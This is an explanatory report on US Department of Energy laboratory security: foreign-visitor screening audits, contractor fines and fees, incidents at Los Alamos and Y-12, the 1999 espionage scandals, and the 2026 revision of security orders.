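GAO also found that laboratories were still failing to identify sensitive subjects. Hosts decided whether a topic was sensitive, and usually no independent expert reviewed their judgment. One Indian citizen from a defense-related facility worked at Los Alamos on the structure of beryllium compounds, although beryllium metal is used in nuclear weapons. Laboratory managers objected that the official list of sensitive subjects was vague and out of date. They cited inertial confinement fusion, which uses lasers or similar devices to compress fuel and has both energy and weapons uses. It was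 on the list even though researchers around the world published on it freely.

The department's export-control officials thought the managers were reading the rules too narrowly. They argued that a host might know a technique was in the literature but not know what a particular country still lacked. Both sides had a reasonable case, because the host usually understands the science best and the government knows more about the visitor's country. In 1996, Livermore and Sandia began combining the two kinds of knowledge by having a weapons or export-control specialist look at requests.

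### What can a background check detect?

The department accepted GAO's recommendations in 1997 but said the auditors overrated background checks. GAO replied that a check was only one factor in a decision, and that GAO was only asking the department to follow its own order.

The department had a point about the checks themselves. A search of FBI and CIA files can reveal that a visitor is a suspected intelligence officer or has links to a terrorist group, but only if an American agency has already come across that person. The search also cannot predict what a visitor will do later. Someone who arrives with honest intentions may come under pressure from their government a year into the job.

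Puglisi, the former counterintelligence officer, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in 2025 that China collects technology through scientists, business people and students, and that its laws can compel citizens to hand over information. In her view, the existing safeguards suited an older threat, which came from intelligence officers and involved plainly illegal acts.

The longer questionnaire partly addresses her concern. Staff can compare a list of coauthors or patents with public records, and a scientist's publications may reveal a link to a military institute that is missing from intelligence files. Other answers, such as where a brother works, are harder to verify. Applicants must certify that their answers are true and can face prosecution for lying, though that threat will do less to deter someone who is already spying.

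In the 1990s, officials rarely turned a visitor away because of a worrying check result. They typically let the visit go ahead but shortened it, tightened the escort, or limited the buildings and subjects it covered. This seems a sensible use of uncertain information, but it depends on getting the result before the visitor arrives, so the late checks of the 1980s did little to help the people supervising those visits.

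Nobody has published a good estimate of how many spies the checks miss. The CIA refused to give GAO its background data, and the FBI would not share details of possible espionage at the laboratories. The 4% rate measures how often the files contained something suspicious. It can't show how many of those people were dangerous, or how many others were dangerous despite having clean files.

### Did the system improve?

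The department's inspector general began examining how foreign visitors were screened after the scandals of 1999, when Congress suspended many visits to the weapons laboratories. A 2002 audit found familiar failures, including incomplete background checks and visitors who arrived before they were approved.

By the time of the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2008), the department had fixed some of these problems, and the weak point was supervision. Inspectors reviewed visits at four laboratories and two headquarters offices. At one science laboratory, 12 of 23 hosts didn't know what was in their own visitors' security plans, nor did 4 of 9 at another. Many said an administrator kept the plans and had never shown them to the hosts. All the hosts had taken the required training.

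Some visitors also kept their access after it should have ended. At one laboratory, 14 of 27 foreign nationals still had access they no longer needed, including one who had reportedly taken a job in Italy. In the worst case, a visitor whose assignment the laboratory had revoked used his badge to enter twice the following month, after working hours. His background check had expired. Site officials learned of the entries from the inspectors, and no one could explain what he had been doing there.

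Two science laboratories often gave users of their research facilities two years of access because nobody knew in advance when they would need the machine. A user might finish in a week and keep a working badge for the rest of the period. Shorter approvals would prevent this, but they would add paperwork whenever an experiment ran late.

A decade later, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Department of Energy's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2019) examined 534 visits and assignments at three laboratories and one headquarters office. Three-quarters of the records (398) had missing or inaccurate information, and 79 visits lacked a clearly valid approval. In 50 of those 79 cases, the approver was not on the list of people authorized to approve visits.

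The findings on background checks were better. Of 268 required checks, staff had missed 11, completed 23 too late and let 2 expire during the visit. About 13% were faulty, compared with 92% in the 1988 audit. A difference this large probably reflects real progress, even though the two audits covered different sites and rules.

The faults were also concentrated at one unnamed site, which accounted for 35 of the 36 faulty checks and all 34 missing security plans. It used a planning guide that headquarters offices maintain, so it may well have been the headquarters office in the sample. If so, the three contractor-run laboratories had only one faulty check among them. Many of the record errors were clerical. At another site, for example, 134 records lacked the approver's name.

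Clerical errors can still matter, because the department shares the database with an FBI task force that tracks terrorists. The inspectors found no sign of unauthorized access at the four sites. They blamed most of the lapses on unclear rules and a lack of training.

The DOE Office of Inspector General found in *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) that the department and its laboratories inconsistently applied their rules on activities sponsored by foreign governments. The inspectors warned that this could leave conflicts of interest undetected. These rules apply to people who already have a job or a contract, whom screening on entry would not cover.

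### Who signs off?

Dabbar, the former under secretary, told the senators in 2025 that when he introduced the controls in the first Trump administration, decisions on Chinese visitors had to come to his level. He said he had since heard that officials had delegated many of those decisions to individual laboratories, and that a Chinese citizen on a laboratory's staff could recommend a group of visitors from China. Much of this was secondhand, and Senator Heinrich asked him to send the committee specific examples.

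Richmond, who held a similar post under President Biden, described a different process. A laboratory's leaders and its counterintelligence officer would discuss who was coming, what they would work on and which areas they could enter. If the two sides disagreed, the case went to her. She said none of the cases that reached her was concerning.

Both accounts could be true, because Dabbar was talking about who makes routine decisions and Richmond about who settles disputes. A laboratory could approve hundreds of Chinese visitors without involving an under secretary, as long as its counterintelligence officer didn't object.

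The 2026 orders keep this arrangement for most visits. The head of the department's local office can approve a visit and may delegate that power to the laboratory director, who may pass it on to another US citizen on the staff. Counterintelligence officers advise on every request from a country of risk but cannot veto it. If an officer and the local office disagree about the risk, the case goes to a senior official in the responsible program at headquarters. If that official and the department's intelligence director also disagree, an under secretary decides. A disputed case can reach an under secretary without both disagreements only if the visitor's topic is on the restricted list.

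The new rules deal with Dabbar's most striking example. A Chinese citizen on the staff may not host Chinese visitors, and only a US citizen may approve those visitors.

Dabbar wanted to go further and make the under secretaries the sole approvers for countries of risk, with no power to delegate. This would make it clear who was to blame for a bad decision, and it would take the choice away from laboratory directors, who benefit from the visitors' work. But if each Chinese short visit and research assignment in fiscal 2025 had needed its own decision, the under secretaries would have faced about 13 every working day, not counting employees, facility users or Russians. With that workload, they would probably end up relying on the same local advice.

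Senator Cotton raised a different weakness, that a person rejected by one laboratory can apply to another. GAO found such a case in 1988. The shared database now records denials, so the second laboratory should be able to find out about the rejection if staff at the first filled in the record properly.

### Counting the visitors

Published totals differ so much because they measure different things. About 55,000 foreign nationals took part in visits and assignments across the department over fiscal 2014 to 2016, including about 20,000 from sensitive countries or state sponsors of terrorism. In fiscal 2023 alone, 40,000 foreign nationals had access. These figures don't prove that the number of visitors doubled from the earlier average of about 18,000 a year, because someone who came every year may appear only once in the earlier total, and the later one may include more remote users.

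The figures for Chinese nationals are even harder to compare.

| Published figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 Chinese and Russian nationals | Fiscal 2023 | Everyone with access, however brief |
| 28,028 Chinese visitors | September 2021 to August 2024 | Probably visits or approvals over three years |
| About 3,200 Chinese nationals | Fiscal 2024 | People approved for access, without permanent residents |
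| More than 5,000 uses by Chinese nationals | Fiscal 2025 | Sessions at user facilities, in person or remote |

The second figure comes to about 9,300 a year, almost three times the third. It is much closer to the total of about 10,300 for every kind of Chinese access in fiscal 2025, including employment and each use of a machine. The 28,028 visitors therefore probably include people counted more than once.

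The fiscal 2024 figure of 3,200, by contrast, matches the sum of short visits and research assignments in fiscal 2025. This may be a coincidence, since the years differ, but it would make sense if the fiscal 2024 count left out employees and most facility users. In that case, the apparent collapse in Chinese access in 2024 and tripling in 2025 may only reflect a difference in who was counted.

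## What can the government make an operating contractor do about security?

The Energy Department's security rules, including those on foreign visitors, apply to laboratory staff through the operating contract. In 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson wanted Los Alamos to discipline three employees over security failures, but he could only recommend it because they worked for the University of California. *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* (Utt 1999), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, treated the episode as a painful example of how little control the department had.

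The department has more power over the contractor than over the contractor's staff. It can add requirements to the contract, cut the fee, fine the contractor for lapses with classified information and, in the end, hire a different one.

### From an order to a login screen

If Department of Energy headquarters decided to require a second proof of identity from everyone who logs in to a laboratory's unclassified network, the rule would naturally go in the department's cybersecurity order, O 205.1D. The department's *Departmental Directives Program* (2024) describes how officials change an order. The office in charge of the subject asks a board of senior officials for permission and agrees on a timetable. Other offices comment on the draft, and the deputy secretary settles any dispute they can't resolve. The laboratory directors may have an adviser on the board.

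Drafting a security order can take years. According to Golden's *Physical Protection (DOE O 473.1A)* (2023), a team of federal and contractor experts began revising the order on physical protection in June 2019. They received more than 2,500 comments over four rounds of review and accepted most of them, some with changes. The deputy secretary approved the order in August 2021. So contractors help write the rules that bind them. They know what will work at a laboratory, but they also have reasons to prefer rules that are cheap to follow.

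A new rule's requirements for contractors go into an attachment that has to make sense on its own. A contracting officer, the federal employee who can change the contract, then asks the laboratory's operator how the rule would affect its costs, schedule and technical work. The operator can suggest how to tailor the requirements, although the officer is supposed to add them to the contract unaltered wherever possible. The operator can't refuse indefinitely, because a management and operating contract, unlike most other contracts, lets the officer impose a change.

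Federal employees normally have twelve months to put a new order into effect. For contractors, each federal office sets its own timetable, which can be short. The department approved a new general security order on August 5, 2026, and it was in Fermilab's contract by August 18. Officials can also make mistakes when they update a contract. At NLR in Colorado, a contract modification restored an order on technical security, which deals with threats such as listening devices, because someone had "errantly removed" it from the list.

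The laboratory must next interpret the requirement and turn it into a procedure. For example, "everyone who logs in" might or might not include a student in Germany who only downloads public data. A laboratory can ask for an "equivalency" to use a different method or an "exemption" to skip a requirement. The department tells its drafters to set goals and leave the methods open where they can, though security orders may be more specific. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they may not suit both a weapons laboratory and an X-ray source.

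Finally, someone has to check that the login screen asks for the second proof. The contractor assesses its own work, and federal staff review both the work and the assessment, but they may not know what standard to apply. *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight* (Camden, 2026) reports an August 2026 GAO finding that the department lacked clear criteria for judging contractors' oversight of themselves at nuclear cleanup sites in Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos. Cleanup contractors are separate from the companies that run the laboratories, but the department relies on self-assessment at both. Headquarters also has weaknesses. *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a review that the accounting firm KPMG carried out for the inspector general.

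### Who pays for security?

Because the government reimburses its costs, an operating contractor can't raise its profit simply by spending less on security. But the laboratory's budget is limited, so money spent on security isn't available for research. Some security money comes from separate budget lines, and the rest comes from overhead, which the laboratory adds to the cost of each project. If a laboratory with $1 billion of research spends another $5 million of overhead on monitoring its network, the average project loses half a percent of its money.

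The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board panel found in 1999 that security usually lost this competition. Security officials often did not control their own budgets, and managers diverted the funds to other priorities. The department's spending on safeguards and security had fallen by about a third over a decade. In fiscal 1997 it budgeted $3.7 million for counterintelligence but spent only $2.3 million.

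It didn't always spend its security money where the danger was. A 1996 inspector general's report found that Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed guard, on or off duty. Guns and fences are easy to count and show to an inspector, while the work of a counterintelligence officer who talks to scientists before they travel is much harder to show, even if it prevents more harm.

Contractors have complained about new duties that come without new money. When the department proposed fines for security violations, several asked for more funding and time. The department answered that the fines only enforced existing requirements. That was true, but a laboratory that had treated some of those requirements as low priorities would now have to pay to meet them.

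### Fines

In a March 1998 assessment of the department's security oversight, the support staff for the government's nuclear command and control system concluded that "short of wholesale contract termination" the department had no adequate system of penalties and rewards for contractors' day-to-day security. The 1999 panel quoted this with approval.

The Department of Energy could already withhold some of a contractor's fee for poor performance. It could also fine contractors for violating nuclear safety rules, but the law exempted seven named operators, including the universities that ran Los Alamos, Livermore, Argonne and Princeton's fusion laboratory. People usually called this the nonprofit exemption, although it also covered AT&T for its work at Sandia. According to a department report on enforcement in 1998, contractors had paid their safety fines in full except where they were exempt.

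Congress changed this in October 1999, during the uproar over alleged Chinese spying. The new law let the department fine a contractor up to $100,000 for each violation of department rules on protecting classified or sensitive information. It also required every contract to include a scale of fee reductions for such violations. The seven named operators lost their immunity from security fines once they signed a new contract or an extension, but their fines in any year could not exceed their fees for that year.

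The department took more than five years to put the fines into effect. It published a draft rule in April 2002 and received comments only from contractors' representatives. It issued the final rule, the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005), in January 2005. Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to $187,668 per violation, according to *Civil penalties* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

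These fines apply only to classified information, though separate fines cover some unclassified information about nuclear weapons programs. Congress had written "classified or sensitive", but the department dropped "sensitive" because neither the law nor the government as a whole had defined it. As a result, the department can't normally use this rule to fine a laboratory that leaves an unclassified server open to hackers, or that lets a foreign visitor keep a badge after an assignment ends. At a laboratory devoted to open science, the department has to rely mostly on the fee and the contract.

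The department can't fine individual employees, though a person who knowingly passes on nuclear weapons secrets can face criminal charges. A contractor that finds a violation, reports it and fixes it promptly may pay no fine. This leniency makes sense, because the government would never hear about many lapses unless contractors reported them. A rise in reported violations could therefore be a sign of better security.

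Nonprofit contractors still have some protection from fines. In its 2005 rule, the department declined to extend the cap on fines beyond the seven contractors named in the safety law. Later that year, Congress amended that law to replace the names with a general limit for all nonprofit contractors. The security law refers to that passage, so the cap now seems to cover any nonprofit that runs a laboratory under a newer contract.

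### How much is the fee worth?

A contractor can lose far more in fees than it pays in fines. In fiscal 2014, for example, Los Alamos had an annual budget of about $2.2 billion, and its operator, a consortium called Los Alamos National Security, could earn a fee of about $63 million. *Nuclear Contractors Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* (2015), from the watchdog group POGO, reported that the government cut the award fee by 90 percent after a bad year.

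| | Amount | Share of the laboratory's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fee available in fiscal 2014 | $63 million | 2.9% |
| Fee the consortium lost | $57 million | 2.6% |
| Largest fine for one violation today | $187,668 | 0.009% |

That one fee decision cost the contractor as much as about 300 maximum fines would. The main reason for the cut was a safety failure. Los Alamos had badly packed a drum of waste, which burst in an underground repository and released radiation.

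Only part of the fee usually depends on security, because the department also grades research, safety, construction and management. If a tenth of the Los Alamos fee had depended on security, a complete failure would have cost the consortium about $6 million, or 0.3% of the budget. The fee is a better comparison than the budget, because the fee is what the contractor's owners earn, while the budget passes through the contractor to pay for salaries and equipment. A company would probably try to avoid losing a tenth of its earnings.

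It is harder to show whether senior managers' attention changes how a scientist handles a document. According to Government Executive's *Contract Reform Is Risky Business* (1999), GAO reported that June that the department did not know whether tying contracts to performance had improved its contractors' work. A large fee can also tempt managers to concentrate on whatever the graders measure.

### Replacing the contractor

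The government can also let the contract expire and choose another operator, but it rarely does. In July 2026 it signed a new five-year contract with Argonne's existing operator, UChicago Argonne (Bennet, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*, 2026). A 1994 department review concluded that there was too little competition for major contracts and too little accountability, according to the Department of Energy's *Contract Reform Self Assessment* (1997).

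Contractors have worked hard to avoid competing for their contracts. The inspector general found in 2014 that Sandia's operator, a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, had illegally used federal money between 2009 and 2011 to lobby for an extension of its contract. POGO noted that Sandia officials had used federal funds similarly in 1998 and 2003.

Replacing the contractor is also a limited change. The new operator brings in a director and some senior managers but keeps nearly all the staff, because few other people know how to maintain a nuclear warhead. Most of the scientists, guards and computer administrators whose habits the government wants to change therefore keep their jobs.

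The department can threaten a contractor with the loss of its contract without ending the contract early. After the 2014 failure at Los Alamos, the consortium had to earn an extension in every later review to keep its contract beyond 2017. It failed to do so, and the department held a new competition.

### Classified files in a mobile home

The best test of the fines came in October 2006, when police in Los Alamos went to a mobile home on a drug call and found computer storage drives and several hundred pages of classified documents that belonged to the laboratory. A young woman employed by a subcontractor to scan old records into a digital archive had taken them home. She said she wanted to catch up on her work, and investigators found no sign that she had passed the material to anyone. She later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

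In this case, an ordinary worker got around a very expensive security system by copying files from the classified network onto a small drive and walking out. Keeping that network off the internet did not stop her, and nationality rules would not have either, because she was an American with a clearance.

The new consortium had taken over Los Alamos only four months earlier, in June 2006. Until then, the University of California had run it alone. In July 2007 the department proposed to fine the university $3 million and the consortium $300,000, reasoning that the main weaknesses dated from the university's time. Fines were then limited to $100,000 per violation, so a $3 million fine required at least thirty violations, or thirty days of a continuing one.

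The same event produced very different penalties. The university's proposed fine was more than a third of the roughly $8 million fee it had been earning each year. The consortium's fine was less than half a percent of the maximum fee it could earn, about $79 million. The larger fine also had less deterrent value because the university had already lost its position as sole operator.

The energy secretary also issued the consortium a compliance order, which required it to correct the problems by a deadline or risk further fines. Such an order may have more effect than a fine for past violations, because the contractor can still avoid the penalty by doing the work. The laboratory later moved much of its classified material into fewer, more closely supervised vaults.

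The 1999 law therefore addressed part of the 1998 complaint by allowing the government to punish a contractor without ending its contract, and the government used that power. But the most severe consequence fell on a federal official, the head of the NNSA, who lost his job in January 2007 after the energy secretary decided that he had not done enough about repeated security failures.

### Do companies guard secrets better than universities?

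After years of security trouble at Los Alamos, including a shutdown in 2004, the department opened the laboratory's contract to competition for the first time. Many critics had argued that a university should not run a weapons laboratory, because academics value openness, while a defense company handles secrets every day and fires careless people. Two consortiums have operated Los Alamos since the competition, and the University of California has belonged to both.

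| Operator of Los Alamos | Years | Members | Run for profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | 1943–2006 | The university alone | No |
| Los Alamos National Security | 2006–2018 | University of California, Bechtel and two other companies | Yes |
| Triad National Security | Since 2018 | University of California, Texas A&M system, Battelle | No |

It is difficult to say whether security improved. The files in the mobile home were discovered in the first consortium's fifth month, too early to judge the consortium by them. Its most expensive failure over the following years involved nuclear waste, but few known cases of espionage might only mean that nobody got caught. Counts of reported incidents are a poor guide because they depend on how diligently the laboratory looks for and reports lapses.

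When the type of manager at Los Alamos changed in 2006, the fee also rose almost tenfold, and the department was watching the laboratory more closely because of the earlier scandals. The university and most of the staff stayed. Even if security improved, it would be hard to credit the companies. The department evidently did not think a profit-making operator was essential to security when it chose a nonprofit consortium in 2018.

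The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which no university helped run, is stronger evidence against relying on companies. Y-12 processes highly enriched uranium, which is used in many nuclear weapons. A partnership of Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel ran the plant at the time, and a private security firm supplied the guards. Before dawn on July 28, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the wall of the building where the uranium is stored. They had time to paint slogans and splash blood on the wall before a guard stopped them.

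The department's inspector general found that important cameras had been broken for months and that guards had grown used to false alarms. One company was responsible for repairing the cameras, and another employed the guards who needed them. Federal officials at the site knew about the repair backlog but didn't intervene, partly because they understood that the contractor was supposed to oversee itself.

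Protesters on foot broke into Y-12 even though it had everything that was supposed to make corporate management safer, including experienced defense contractors, professional guards and a mission with almost no open science. Its weaknesses were neglected equipment, divided responsibility and passive supervision, which can occur under any kind of contractor. One break-in doesn't show that companies are worse than universities at security, and keeping out intruders is a very different problem from stopping a scientist from talking too freely at a conference.

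### Was Washington the weaker partner?

Utt thought the government needed to supervise its contractors more closely. He pointed out that most of the lapses of the 1990s involved contractors' employees. He wanted the weapons laboratories moved to the Defense Department, which deals with secrets every day.

The 1999 panel criticized Washington more harshly. Until that spring, Sandia was accountable to nine security organizations within the department. When the panel asked officials whom they reported to, they usually answered "It depends." A 1994 departmental review had already found that the many security offices duplicated each other's guidance and made unnecessary requests for information. A laboratory could therefore spend a lot of time answering questions about security while nobody was clearly responsible for it.

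According to Freedberg's 1999 Government Executive article, *The Science of Secrets*, the laboratories received money from several headquarters offices, reported to another through field offices, and took policy instructions from still others. Victor Reis, the official who funded the weapons laboratories' work, said that only his immediate staff reported to him. A laboratory that disliked an instruction could often appeal to another office or to its friends in Congress.

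Turnover made this worse. The department had nine secretaries in its first 22 years. The panel accused career officials in the department and at the laboratories of defeating reforms by "waiting them out". Deputy secretary Charles Curtis drew up a list of security measures in late 1996, but they lapsed after he left. The official who was acting secretary in 1998 later testified that nobody had told her about them.

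Both the contractors and the Department of Energy were responsible for the unchecked foreign visits to Los Alamos and Sandia in the mid-1990s. More obedient contractors would not have asked for an exemption from the background checks, but the department granted it and then did not look at the results.

If contractors are the problem, the department should write more rules and send more inspectors, but more rules from more offices could make security worse if the problem is headquarters. Scientists lose research time to the rules, and security staff do paperwork when they could be looking for real weaknesses. People who have to follow many rules that seem pointless may also stop taking the important ones seriously. The strongest evidence for this view is the department's record in the 1990s, when it had plenty of orders and still performed badly.

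### The rewriting of August 2026

The Department of Energy took up this argument in 2026, releasing a large set of revised rules on August 13. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), officials cited more than thirty years of outside reviews that had found the rules needlessly complicated, and promised to keep security standards rigorous. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counted about 58 orders and similar documents that the department had revised or cancelled, 34 of them in the laboratory's contract.

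The largest change to security was the Department of Energy's order *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), or O 470.7, which replaced eight others, including the one on physical protection that had taken two years to draft. It covers nuclear material, dangerous chemicals and germs, and classified information. The old orders required much the same detailed methods at every site. Under the new one, each site has a federally approved security plan based on its own risks. The department can fine a contractor for breaking an approved plan where nuclear material or classified information is involved.

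The order also tries to separate the contractor's role from the government's. A contractor analyzes the risks and reports on its own performance, but only a federal official may decide to accept a security risk. In principle, this settles the old question of who is responsible. It also demands a lot of the federal staff at each site, who must know enough to challenge a contractor's analysis. The passive supervision at Y-12 and GAO's recent findings at the cleanup sites give reason to doubt that they always will.

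On August 5, the day the deputy secretary approved O 470.7, the department also reissued three orders for weapons work. *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) protects the weapons, *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) protects information about the devices that prevent unauthorized use, and *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026) protects information about homemade nuclear bombs.

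The security rules that matter most for open science changed much less. The contract for Fermilab, an open-science laboratory, shows which orders the August revision affected there.

| Subject of the order | Latest change in Fermilab's contract |
|---|---|
| General security (O 470.7) | August 18, 2026 |
| Independent federal oversight | August 18, 2026 |
| Access for foreign nationals | April 2, 2026 |
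| Insider threats | May 28, 2025 |
| Cybersecurity (O 205.1D) | None since the contract began |
| Counterintelligence | None since the contract began |
| Work sponsored by foreign governments | None since the contract began |

The department was tightening some rules while it simplified others. In February it released an intelligence order that made counterintelligence requirements mandatory in contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026). The stricter foreign access order followed in March. Fermilab's list still did not include the intelligence order in August, perhaps because the laboratory does so little secret work.

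A cancelled order's requirements stay in force at a laboratory until someone changes the contract, so two laboratories may follow different rules for months. Fermilab removed four old security orders from its contract within two weeks. Berkeley Lab expected to spend weeks or months updating its own policies and training.

Frequent rewriting of security orders also has drawbacks. *EHSS-50 Security Policy Updates* (Hojnacke, 2023) describes the department's 2023 decision to split its main security order into parts. One of the new orders, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024), lasted twenty months before O 470.7 merged the subjects again. Each time, contracting officers had to amend contracts, and laboratories had to revise procedures and retrain staff. Contractors who have seen several such cycles have some reason to wait before making expensive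 changes.

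## What happened when access was tightened after the scandals of 1999 to 2004?

Between 1999 and 2004 the weapons laboratories went through three public scandals over nuclear secrets. None is known to have involved a foreign visitor, but the government suspended visits from sensitive countries. It also gave scientists lie detector tests and created a new agency. In 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped most of the laboratory's work, some of it for months.

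### Seven warheads and one suspect

In May 1999 a select committee of Congress, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, published its findings on Chinese espionage. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee thought the Energy Department's security was so poor that China had been able to acquire classified information on seven types of American nuclear warhead.

By then the public already knew of a suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a physicist of Taiwanese descent and naturalized US citizen who worked at Los Alamos with a security clearance. In April Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had confirmed that someone had moved classified weapons codes from a secure computer system at the laboratory to an unclassified one. The codes are programs that simulate how a nuclear weapon behaves.

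The case against Lee largely collapsed. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that he pleaded guilty to one felony count in September 2000 and went free. The judge said federal authorities had "embarrassed the nation". No court found that Lee had spied for China, but he had broken important rules. He admitted downloading nuclear data onto portable tapes, and the FBI was still looking for several of them.

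Rules on foreign visitors would not have stopped Lee, because he was an American employee whom the government had already investigated and cleared. A technical barrier might have stopped him. In 1986 the department's inspectors warned that users at one weapons laboratory could strip the classified label from a file and move it to the open part of the computer system without anyone noticing. In 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board panel reprinted that warning next to Richardson's statement about the codes.

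### The Rudman panel

President Bill Clinton had asked the board for a review on March 18, 1999, two months before the Cox committee published its findings. The board's chairman, former senator Warren Rudman, led a panel of four. In about 90 days, the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, read more than 700 documents, and visited the three weapons laboratories, Oak Ridge, and the Pantex weapons plant in Texas.

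Officials could speak to the panel without being named, which probably made them franker but makes their claims hard to check. Much of the supporting evidence also went into a classified appendix. Clinton had limited the inquiry to structure and management, so the panel was likely to find problems there, whatever else was wrong.

The panel argued that the department already knew what to fix. Reviews over more than 25 years had identified the same weaknesses, and the department had repeatedly promised changes that did not last. The panel concluded that responsibility was too scattered for anyone to see a reform through, and that many scientists and managers didn't take security seriously. Some staff held high-level clearances only to shorten their walk from the car to the office. At one site, officials refused to fix a weakness because nobody had calculated the probability of a loss. In 1994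 two agents on loan from the FBI complained that their access was limited, and the FBI withdrew them because the department's headquarters did not control the counterintelligence program.

The panel called the foreign visitor program valuable and wanted it to continue with better controls. It did not blame foreign scientists. It also thought both sides had exaggerated. Critics had treated ordinary delay and confusion as conspiracy, while Richardson had gone too far in assuring Americans that their nuclear secrets were now safe. The panel wrote that in most cases the record supported "plausible inferences" about espionage but not "irrefutable proof", and that the actual damage might never be known.

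### Were NASA and DARPA a controlled experiment?

In its boldest claim, the Rudman panel called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort". By its account, NASA, DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for advanced research) and the Energy Department had all produced excellent science, but the first two had respectable security records while the Energy Department's was abominable. The panel reasoned that since other agencies had combined good science with security, the department's structure must be at fault.

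These agencies differ in too many ways for comparing them to amount to a controlled experiment. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays companies and universities to do its research. NASA's best-known work is public. Neither agency designs nuclear warheads, and foreign spies have particular reason to want those designs. With equally good security, Los Alamos would probably still lose more secrets than NASA because more people would be trying to steal them.

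The panel also gave no figures for lapses or thefts at NASA or DARPA. The Energy Department's faults were unusually well documented because the panel had about 115 earlier investigations and reports on them. An agency that outsiders examine less often may look more secure than it is. The panel also listed the National Security Agency as a model for a new weapons agency, and in 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden took a huge collection of secret files from it.

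The comparison supports a weaker claim, that an organization can do advanced research and keep some secrets. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) gave the more useful example of microelectronics companies, which let their scientists discuss the properties of materials openly but keep the design and manufacture of each device secret. This works because the companies know which facts to protect. The example doesn't show that a reorganization would make a weapons laboratory more secure.

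### Suspending visits from sensitive countries

In July 1999, the Department of Energy tightened its order on foreign visitors. According to the National Academies, that policy did not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals, though the current order does. That autumn, Congress suspended visits to the weapons laboratories by people from sensitive countries through the defense act for fiscal 2000.

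The number of visits lost is uncertain because nobody seems to have published a count for the suspension. The 1998 figures give a rough upper limit.

| Source | All foreign visitors, 1998 | From sensitive countries |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | 6,398 | 1,824 |
| Rudman panel | 7,600 | About 2,600 (34%) |

A complete year-long stop would have prevented roughly 1,800 to 2,600 visits. The suspension was temporary, so the real number may have been much lower. Some scientists who were still allowed to come may also have given up because of delays. The department hoped to finish background checks in 10 days, but in late 1999 they were taking far longer.

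The presidents of the three academies, Alberts, Wulf and Shine (1999), had warned against such restrictions in May in *Statement on Scientific Openness and National Security*. They expected other countries to retaliate by closing their own laboratories to Americans. Exchanges mattered for security as well as science, because weapons laboratory staff were helping Russia to protect and account for its weapons-grade nuclear material, which meant visiting Russian sites and receiving Russian visitors. In 1998 employees of the three laboratories made 1,814 official trips to sensitive countries. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center argued that the new limits on cooperation, together with more lie detector tests, threatened American security more than they helped it.

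The academies then appointed a committee to study the question quickly. It reported that about 70 to 75% of the weapons laboratories' work was unclassified and that the department's laboratories did only 1 to 2% of the world's research. The laboratories therefore depended on ideas from elsewhere, even for weapons work. The United States had stopped nuclear tests in 1992, and scientists now judged the condition of old warheads partly with computer models, which drew on open research in materials, lasers and fluid dynamics.

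The committee knew of no study that traced recent losses of classified information to foreign visitors or foreign employees. The only foreign spy it could name at a weapons laboratory was Klaus Fuchs, in the 1940s. The most notorious recent American spies, such as Aldrich Ames of the CIA, were citizens by birth. The committee recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict protection for a small amount of information and much lighter rules for everything else.

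The committee took the apparent absence of losses as a sign that existing procedures were generally adequate. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the committee as a whole had not seen the classified assessments. Los Alamos had also checked only 2% of its Chinese visitors in the mid-1990s, so it was unlikely to detect spies among them. The Rudman panel, which did see classified evidence, thought that foreign intelligence services had penetrated the laboratories only sporadically, though it was sure that some weapons information had been lost.

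Even so, the suspension was poorly matched to the scandal that prompted it, because it did nothing about cleared employees, portable tapes or the connection between secure and open computers.

### Lie detectors

The polygraph, or lie detector, was at least aimed at insiders. It records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The department proposed wider testing in August 1999, and Richardson later required key laboratory staff to take the test. Scientists objected strongly, on philosophical and scientific grounds.

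The scientific objection is largely that when spies are very rare, most people who fail the test will be honest. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and that the test catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 8 spies and 999 honest employees, so fewer than one in a hundred of those who failed would be a spy. The other two spies would pass, and their managers might trust them more as a result. These numbers are invented, but any fairly accurate test has the same problem when spies are this rare.

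A polygraph may still deter someone from spying or prompt a confession, and it makes more sense when investigators already have a suspect. The Defense Department used it mainly in such cases, and a later review of the laboratories recommended that the Energy Department do the same.

### A new agency

The Rudman panel offered Congress a choice between a semi-autonomous weapons agency inside the Energy Department and a fully independent one like NASA. Its members disagreed about which was better, but all of them opposed moving the laboratories to the Defense Department. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at DOE Weapons Labs* (1999) described the semi-autonomous agency as a compromise that lawmakers were about to consider attaching to the defense act. Congress attached it, creating NNSA.

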